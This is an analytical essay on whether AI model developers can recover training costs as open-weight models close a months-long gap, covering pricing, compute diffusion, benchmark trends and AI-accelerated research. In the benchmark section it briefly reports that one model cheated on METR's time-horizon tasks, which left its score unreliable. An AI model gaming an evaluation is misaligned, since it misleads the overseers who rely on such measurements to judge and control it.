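As an illustration, if F is $5 billion and L is 4 months, the developer needs a gross profit of $1.25 billion a month. It would need $2.5 billion a month if the lag were two months and $625 million if it were eight. If running the model takes 70% of revenue, a gross profit of $1.25 billion requires sales of about $4.2 billion a month.

These numbers are close to a real case. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) uses press reports to estimate OpenAI's finances during the four months when GPT-5 was its flagship. The company took in about $6 billion from all its products and spent about $4 billion on the computing to serve them, which left roughly $0.5 billion a month. In the four months before the release, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. Recovering that would take ten months at the same rate, longer than GPT-5's four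 months as flagship. Sevilla and colleagues don't think this loss makes GPT-5 a bad investment, because counting four months of research is somewhat arbitrary and some of the work also went into later models.

Closed models, not open-weight ones, ended GPT-5's run. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably passed it within three months, and OpenAI replaced it after four. But a few closed developers can all charge well above running cost if none starts a price war, and Sevilla and colleagues note that industries with few sellers are often very profitable. Keeping prices up is much harder when any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model. So the date when open-weight models catch up matters more in this economic model than the date when a closed rival does.

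Training costs become harder to recover as models get more expensive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the industry's losses with an example quoted in Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A company trains a model for $1 billion, and the model earns $2 billion the next year. The company still reports a loss because it is by then spending $10 billion on the next model, even though each model earns twice what it cost to train. The example assumes a full year of sales. Revenue of $2 billion a year is $167 million a month, so even if the model cost nothing to run, recovering the $1 billion would take six months. Dubach objects that open models might catch up in six months. If they caught up in four, the company would never recover a third of its $1 billion.

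Costs in Amodei's example grow tenfold a year. Grogan cites an estimate that the training costs of frontier models grow about 2.4-fold a year. The table applies that slower rate to the illustrative $5 billion model, which initially just breaks even at a four-month lag.

| Year | Cost of the model | Gross profit needed per month | Payback time if gross profit doubles yearly | Payback time if gross profit triples yearly |
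|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 1 | $12 billion | $3.0 billion | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |
| 2 | $29 billion | $7.2 billion | 5.8 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | $69 billion | $17.3 billion | 6.9 months | 2.0 months |

A developer whose gross profit only doubles each year is losing money on each model by year one, even though open-weight models have come no closer to the frontier. It could spend less on the next model, but some of that spending is already fixed. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers to train and serve models, and TechCentral.ie reports that it must pay regardless of how the business performs.

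The strict model is too harsh in assuming that all customers leave on the day open-weight models catch up. If the developer keeps a quarter of its monthly gross profit for another eight months, it earns the equivalent of two more full months, and the gross profit it needs falls from $1.25 billion to about $830 million a month. How much a developer keeps depends on how hard it is for customers to switch. Taboga lists saved conversations, connections to other software and in-house tests tuned to one model as obstacles. A large enough saving can still outweigh them. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

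### Where the profits would go

If closed developers can't recover their costs, selling access to a model becomes a business with thin margins, and the profits go to companies that own something scarce that customers need alongside the model. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, argues that open weights move profits around the industry without eliminating them. Most customers want a working service, and downloaded weights don't include the other things it requires: chips, software that turns the model into a useful agent, a source of current information and a supplier that will accept legal responsibility.

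Chipmakers do well in this market because a host's running cost includes the price of its chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Its shares had fallen 17% over a few days in January 2025 because DeepSeek's R1 seemed to show investors that AI would need fewer chips. Cloud companies also benefit when capacity is short, as it was when Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted it.

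The companies most at risk are those with little to sell except a model. When K3 came out, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax fell 35% and 17%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, fell about 1%. Taboga cautions that other news, including a fall in semiconductor stocks, was moving markets on the same days, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

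Distribution and data also matter. In *A Change in AI Strategy* (October 2026), Tunguz suggested that models may have just become a commodity and advised AI companies to own the product that customers open every day, even if it runs on a rival's model. OpenAI had already agreed to resell open-weight models through the hosting company Baseten. A company in that position also sees which model does best on each task and can use that data to train its own.

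Cheap models could still make the whole market bigger. Tunguz reports that prices had fallen 41% since July while use had risen 50%. On those figures, spending would have fallen by about 11%, because use would have had to rise 69% to offset the price cut. But *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) cites Citadel Securities research that found overall spending on AI rising as prices fell.

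China has already had a price war of this kind. In May 2024, according to ifeng Tech's *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026), DeepSeek cut its price to a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's, Alibaba cut its own by 97% and Baidu made its main models free. Large companies could recover their losses by renting out computing power, but start-ups couldn't. One of them, 01.AI, gave up training very large models in January 2025. By August 2025, more than 70% of 17 Chinese suppliers were raising prices. Commodity pricing may therefore end once enough sellers have dropped out, at least where licences stop new hosts from entering.

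Steel is a longer precedent. Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, describes how mini-mills, small plants with electric furnaces, entered the American steel market in the 1960s with rebar, the lowest grade. Nucor built its first mill for $6 million when a traditional steelworks cost $500 million or more. The established producers gave up rebar, which earned them little, and concentrated on better grades. Mini-mills then moved into structural steel and later sheet metal, until the old producers had no higher-grade market left. Closed AI developers would be making the same retreat if they left routine work to open-weight models and kept the hardest 5% of queries.

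Unlike the steel producers, who ran out of higher grades, AI developers still have harder tasks to move on to. If the lag stays fixed, open-weight models will be able to do each new kind of task a few months after frontier models can, and by then closed developers may be selling models that can do another. AI will follow the same path as steel only if capability levels off or customers stop caring about the new tasks.

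### Why a short lag is not enough

The commodity case is weakest where it assumes that a short lag is enough to make models a commodity. L is only one of the three quantities in the payback condition. Another is monthly gross profit, which depends on how much extra buyers will pay for the best closed model. That premium depends on how far the frontier moves in L months and how much buyers value that progress. If the lag falls from four months to two but the developer's monthly gross profit doubles, it earns as much from each model as before. If monthly gross profit triples, the developer earns 50% more from each model in half the time.

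Anthropic has made money with open-weight models roughly as far behind the frontier as they are now. Its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and operating margins normally count research as a cost. In the latest quarter that TechCentral.ie covers, more than 80% of its revenue came from models less than six months old. A developer with so little income from older models has to earn its money back quickly. But Anthropic's customers were spending mostly on its newest models, which is evidence against the idea that they had settled for an older one that was good enough.

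## The case that rapid growth keeps a short lead valuable

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Much of that revenue came from agents that write software. In August, Cloutier and colleagues judged that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same jobs, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. Anthropic's revenue had already grown sevenfold by the time these substitutes arrived.

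People who expect capability to keep growing fast predict a repeating cycle. At first, only closed developers sell models that can do a new kind of work. By the time open-weight models can do it cheaply, the best closed models can do something else that open-weight models can't. On this view, closed developers make their money from new capabilities, even as older ones become commodities.

### The access effect and the performance effect

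Capability can spread widely and still leave the same developers ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how, starting from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips had become cheaper for the same computing power, and better algorithms needed less of it. The performance p that a developer gets for i dollars of computing is

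p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time.

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the developers who spend the most can reach levels no one has reached before. This is the performance effect. Anyone who considers only the access effect will expect the leaders to lose their advantage.

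They illustrate this with a "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes some threshold. At first, no developer can afford to train a model with X. As efficiency improves, a large investor can afford it, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual or a small research group. By then, the large investor has models with capabilities far beyond X.

Some made-up figures from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, help to put numbers on this. He supposes that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Let X mean solving 80% of the tasks, and extend his pattern through three tenfold gains in efficiency:

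| Efficiency | $100 million developer | $10 million developer | $1 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 times better | 80% (reaches X) | 60% | 40% |
| 100 times better | 100% | 80% (reaches X) | 60% |
| 1,000 times better | 100% | 100% | 80% (reaches X) |

The $10 million developer catches up in the bottom row only because no score can exceed 100%, a limit Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. The access effect continues after the performance effect ends. Ceilings can also be practical. For example, a voice-control program needs to recognise only a fixed set of commands. This is the usefulness plateau described earlier, and the case for rapid growth depends on enough valuable work having no such ceiling.

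Thresholds help the leader, because until the $10 million developer reaches capability X, the $100 million developer is the only one that can sell it, and may have a monopoly. The leader also has an advantage in contests such as trading and lawsuits, even close to the ceiling on performance.

### How well the framework has held up

The same reasoning gives a formula for the lag. If the leader spends k times as much as the follower and efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, the follower matches the leader's current level after

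L = log(k) / log(a) years.

In early 2025 Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. With those figures, the formula gives a lag of 6 to 9.5 months. He separately judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. The two ranges fit well, but all of these figures are estimates by the head of a competing company, and a company's total chips are only a rough guide to how much computing power it uses for one model.

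V3's low cost also fits this framework. Amodei estimated that, on the usual trend, a model somewhat worse than the American ones of a year earlier should have cost about an eighth as much to train. DeepSeek's methods were clever, but in this framework they are an expected instance of the access effect. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that the leading American companies constantly find efficiencies of their own. Amodei expected both sides to spend the savings on better models instead of cutting their budgets, which is the performance effect.

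The lag since then is harder to explain. Pilz and colleagues' basic model holds everyone's spending constant, but they point out that the leaders had been raising theirs faster than everyone else, which should widen the lead. If the leader's spending doubles relative to the follower's each year and efficiency improves fourfold a year, the lag in their formula grows by six months a year. Amodei also expected export controls to make the gap in chips much larger. Yet the average lag has stayed at about five months since 2024. Either open-weight developers have raised their effective spending nearly as fast as the leaders, or they have benefited from something the formula leaves out, such as learning from the leaders' methods and outputs.

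The basic model also assumes that people use only the models they train themselves. But once the mid-sized developer publishes its weights, the $1 million developer gets X immediately, without the wait shown in the bottom row of the table. Open weights greatly speed up the access effect for everyone with less money than the publisher, but they don't shorten the leader's head start over the publisher.

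### How a lead could compound

With a fixed lag and steady exponential growth, the frontier stays ahead of open-weight models by a constant multiple. Some people expect that multiple to grow, because being ahead may make it easier to get further ahead.

A short lead is valuable partly because the developer with the best model earns more and can buy more computing power for the next one. The developer can also learn what to train next from its agent's failures on customers' real work. The developer of an open-weight model sees little of this data when other companies host the model. But many business customers don't want anyone to keep their data. Sacra notes that Fireworks sells access to Kimi K3 with a promise not to retain customers' data, and thezvi lists data retention among the problems that held back Claude Fable.

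The best model can also help build the next one. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic told investors that this "compounds" its gains and strengthens its lead. According to thezvi, having its models build their successors is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Code is only part of research, though, so a 90% share of the code doesn't mean research goes ten times as fast.

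Even if this loop is strong, it need not lengthen the lag. Suppose a developer's speed depends only on how good its own best model is. An open-weight developer that reaches Anthropic's July level in December then gets the same boost Anthropic got in July, and follows the same path five months later. The lag stays at five months while progress accelerates, so the ratio grows.

For the lag itself to grow, the leader needs an advantage that the follower still lacks when it reaches the same level. That advantage could be secret methods or many more chips for running AI researchers. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. Since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, has been worth more each month than its staff costs, excluding pay in shares. Followers can get some of the same help by renting Claude, but they have to pay those prices.

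Automated research might also let more developers share the lead. In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which would be abundant once AI is very capable, and that advances in algorithms already spread faster than almost any other technology. Amodei conceded that if models could build models, that ability might spread through the economy. He thought this would commoditise the whole economy at once, but only long after what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" arrives.

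Amodei applied the compounding argument to governments in his essay on DeepSeek. If only the United States and its allies had the millions of chips needed for AI that is smarter than almost all humans, a temporary lead might turn into a lasting one. If China had them too, both sides would have such AI. Amodei uses this to argue for export controls, which would also hold back some of his company's competitors. The argument depends on strong compounding, and he calls a lasting advantage only a possibility.

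### A few sellers and a moving price ladder

Amodei expects three or four companies to share the frontier, as in cloud computing. A newcomer might need $100 billion and a great deal of scarce expertise, and by entering it would push down the profits it came for. He compares the result to a Cournot equilibrium, the standard economic model of a market with a few sellers who each decide how much to produce. With N identical sellers, a running cost of c and demand that falls in a straight line from a highest price of v, the price settles at

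(v + N × c) / (N + 1).

If v is $10 and c is $2, a monopolist charges $6, three sellers charge $4 and ten charge about $2.70. Three sellers therefore still earn a healthy margin.

Sellers do much worse in economists' model of direct price competition, where two sellers are enough to drive the price down to cost if their products are identical and each can serve the whole market. AI developers probably fall somewhere in between. They buy computing well before they know what demand will be, and a company with no spare chips gains little by undercutting its rivals. Amodei also thinks models differ more than cloud services do, even in the kinds of coding they are good at.

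As in the commodity case, open-weight models put a ceiling on the frontier price. The ceiling is the cost of running the open-weight model plus what the frontier model's extra quality is worth to the buyer. In the example, if an open-weight model costs $2 to run and the extra quality is worth $1, the three sellers can charge at most $3. If rapid growth raises the value of that extra quality to $5, the ceiling is $7 and the sellers can charge their $4.

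Patel concluded from this that the industry needs progress never to stop, because a developer earns its margin only while its model beats the alternatives. Amodei disagreed and pointed to the cost of entry. That cost would deter a would-be rival developer, but a cloud company that has downloaded a model for free doesn't face it, so Patel seems right on this point. A deliberate slowdown would cause the same problem as a plateau if open-weight developers didn't join it. *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, a 2026 article in The Indian Express, notes that Anthropic told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models, although Amodei has called for companies to slow down.

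Prices in autumn 2026 were roughly what this account would predict. A million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable 5.1, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $10 from Sonnet 5.5. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Opus 5.5. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

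IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up* compares AI models to cars, which lose value when the next one comes out, though the gap between models is closer to a quarter than a year. It argues that a company might still pay for the newest model because something gives a company an edge only if it is valuable, rare and hard to imitate. Last year's model is valuable but neither rare nor hard to imitate, since every competitor can have it too.

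Early access is worth most when it is restricted. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A government or company in these programmes can use capabilities that others can't buy. The value of that access depends on whether the government or company can use it to do something lasting, such as fixing its software, before others catch up.

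### Slow adoption

If frontier models lead open-weight models by L months, a customer who takes A months to put a new model to work can use it for L − A months before an open-weight model catches up. With a five-month lead, a customer who needs two months to adopt the model gets three months of this use. A customer who needs six months gets none, so the lead is worth little to them. Faster growth doesn't change that, because they could wait for the open-weight model.

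This objection is strong for new kinds of work and weak for existing ones. A company that already runs coding agents can replace the model quickly. According to Dubach, switching takes two changed lines of code. Anthropic's existing customers were also spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, based on the net revenue retention of about 900% reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, a 2026 article in The Indian Express.

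A company that finds a drug five months before its competitors may get the patent, however long the clinical trials take. Amodei expects AI to speed up trials but says they won't become infinitely fast, so revenue from the drug can arrive late and still depend on who had the better model first. AI developers can also use new models in their own research straight away, without waiting for customers to adopt them.

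### Competition between closed developers

Easy switching also lets customers leave. OpenAI and Anthropic together have been releasing a leading model about every seven weeks, so the nearest substitute for the best closed model is usually another closed model. According to Sacra, many companies use both developers and move work to whichever has the better model for a task. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, report that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and that five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue.

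Anthropic's revenue growth fell to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, from 144% the quarter before. thezvi blames the slowdown partly on disappointing versions of Opus and an impressive rival, OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic lowered Opus prices by 20% in September. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Competitive pressure may increase, because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

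Falling prices are poor evidence that open-weight models are catching up, or even that they are pushing prices down. Competition among closed developers could make frontier models cheap if open-weight models stayed five months behind or didn't exist at all. According to Morningstar data, the price of AI text processing fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, but this competition and cheaper computing account for an unknown share of the drop.

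The usual reply is that usage grows faster than prices fall. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter when price cuts cost it $600 million. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, told Yeni Şafak that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. But total spending could hold up even if any one developer's profit disappeared.

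### Whether revenue can keep up with costs

Rapid growth at the frontier is expensive, so even a valuable lead can fail to meet the payback condition described in the commodity case. So far, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its costs. Computing costs were 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later.

PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated the company's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. On that quarter's revenue of $11.6 billion, gross profit would be about $1.7 billion a month. At that rate, the company could cover the cost of the illustrative $5 billion model from the commodity case in three months, before open-weight models caught up after a five-month lag.

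Anthropic's finances weakened in the third quarter. Computing costs rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, which Anthropic attributes mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, though this was better than the 11% in early press reports. That measure excludes pay in shares and some charitable donations. With those included, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

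Developers have to order computing before they know how much they will sell, and Amodei thinks a company that bought for a boom and misjudged its timing by a single year could go bankrupt. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) says that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending commitments, and that nobody yet knows whether the slower third quarter was a pause or the start of saturation. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under those commitments in the year to September 2027. The payments would take 87% of revenue if it stayed at October's annualised rate of $80 billion, or 44% if it doubled.

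## Whether frontier progress is levelling off

Anthropic's spending commitments make sense only if frontier models keep improving, because open-weight models would otherwise catch up within months.

By December 2026, progress showed no sign of levelling off on tests whose answers a computer can check. It is less clear whether progress has continued at the same rate on work that needs judgement, where models are weaker and good measurements are scarce. In February, Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Most evidence since then is against a plateau, at least in the near term.

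### How progress could stall

Training has diminishing returns. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same number of points on an index such as Epoch AI's, so steady gains need exponential growth in computing. If computing grows by a factor g each year, the yearly gain is

s × log₁₀(g),

where s is the number of points that a tenfold increase adds. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The logarithms are 0.40 and 0.78. If nothing but computing mattered, the frontier would now be gaining about half as much each year as it did then. That would be a slower climb rather than a plateau, and the sum is crude, since chip sales cover the whole industry and developers decide how much of their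 computing goes into training.

Developers also find new ways to use the same chips. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity after pre-training, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. OpenAI's models still improved enormously in those years, because the company had moved its effort to later stages of training and to models that reason before they answer. Perplexity alone would have wrongly suggested a plateau. Pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text.

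The newer methods could also run into limits. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, started as a small part of training costs, so developers could increase spending on it tenfold without a much bigger total budget. Once it takes up most of the budget, that spending can grow only as fast as the budget.

It also needs a way to tell success from failure. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't easily tell whether a new research direction was a good choice, which may take months to become clear. The central question about recent progress, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Capability could plateau for some kinds of work and keep rising for others.

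Money doesn't currently look like the tightest limit on frontier progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. Even Anthropic's growth of 47% in a disappointing third quarter is equivalent to 4.7-fold a year. Chip supply is growing more slowly than revenue, which fits with Anthropic paying high prices for short-term capacity.

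### When AI research speeds itself up

Better algorithms and training methods let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which can then improve the algorithms further. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, and let R be all the research effort so far. Suppose S = R^r, so that each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of efficiency. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort added each month is proportional to S. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

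2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. Here is what happens when the first one takes six months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 15 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 90 months |

Researchers also need chips for experiments, which makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose research effort is L^a × K^(1 − a), where L is AI labour and K is the computing available for experiments. If K stays fixed, doubling L multiplies effort by only 2^a, and the loop accelerates only if a × r is above 1. With a at 0.5, growth in the top row of the table changes from explosive to steady exponential. If each researcher needs a fixed number of chips, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use. Better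 software can reduce the computing each experiment needs, but that won't help much if results from small experiments don't hold for the largest models.

Outsiders can't measure r or a well, because companies keep most of the relevant data secret. A speed-up doesn't prove that the condition holds, because AI can make research faster while it takes over more of the work, even if r is below 1. The speed-up then fades unless something else, such as more chips, keeps research growing.

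### What models achieved in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all the puzzles and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

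Benchmark scores stop rising once a model reaches 100%, even if capability keeps improving. If capability itself had levelled off, new models would stop beating old ones on tests that still had room for improvement. That hasn't happened on the Remote Labor Index, where scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, multiplying the odds of success by about 27. Another 27-fold increase in the odds would bring the score to 95%, after which progress on this benchmark would also appear to level off.

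Time horizons have no upper limit, but evaluators can run out of long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took people 16 hours or more. In June, METR also failed to get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

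METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year. The doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The trend hasn't noticeably slowed or clearly sped up. At this rate, with open-weight models 4.4 months behind, the frontier's time horizon would be about 2.3 times as long as theirs.

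METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to just over four months of progress, which is about as long as the open-weight lag. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

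Epoch AI's index also shows steady progress. GPT-6 Astra scores 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is 16 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the public frontier has kept close to its trend of 14 points a year.

### Real work is a harder test

The best sceptical argument is that even if these results are right, they may not carry over to real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that researchers actually gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment in the models' favour) and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

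Part of that gap arises because METR's human times come from skilled programmers who are new to the task, and an expert in the area may be up to ten times faster. More worryingly, Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

OpenAI's own account sounds quite different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October agents doubled their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The two accounts turn out to be compatible. If the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, OpenAI's success rates imply these horizons:

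| 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

This is a rough fit to two points on each date, and a change of one percentage point in the October figures could move the last column by several minutes. Still, it suggests the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing a fair number of short ones. Some of those failures may come from unclear instructions or faulty tools, and researchers may also have started giving agents harder work. Someone who needs a reliable agent would have noticed much less progress in 2026 than someone who can check its work and try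 again.

The results also vary by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

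These findings are good evidence that models are further from replacing researchers than their benchmark scores suggest. They are weaker evidence of a plateau, because most of them cover a single point in time. OpenAI's figures, which cover several months, show progress on long tasks.

### The speed-up inside Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and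 guessed that about 80% of it came from using AI in research.

Anthropic's unreleased models account for some of the difference between this result and the steady public trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Naam suggests that Anthropic was also partly catching up with the frontier, which a company can do at double speed without moving the frontier any faster. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

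Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence.

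METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. But even its low estimate was for progress to speed up to 1.3 times the earlier pace, so a plateau at Anthropic would fall outside METR's range.

Nathan Lambert, whose doubts about self-improvement are often quoted, also expects fast progress among both open and closed models and sees no barriers ahead. His doubts are about who benefits, and in Interconnects in early 2026 he called it overblown to claim that recursive self-improvement would give closed developers an unassailable advantage. He wrote before METR's assessment, but the assessment is consistent with his view, since a faster frontier doesn't by itself lengthen open models' lag.

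### Forecasts and their record

Most people who forecast AI progress over the past 18 months underestimated it. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

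Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. One of his mistakes was to assume that the faster trend since 2024 would partly fall back to the old one. Another was to underrate small gains at low scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

This record is a reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent plateau, but it mostly covers benchmarks and revenue, and forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right. The record also doesn't show that today's forecasts are too cautious, because many forecasters have since moved their predicted dates earlier.

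The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has revised its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025 it delayed its main milestones by about three years, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. It then brought some of them forward in April (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and much further forward in November. The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one.

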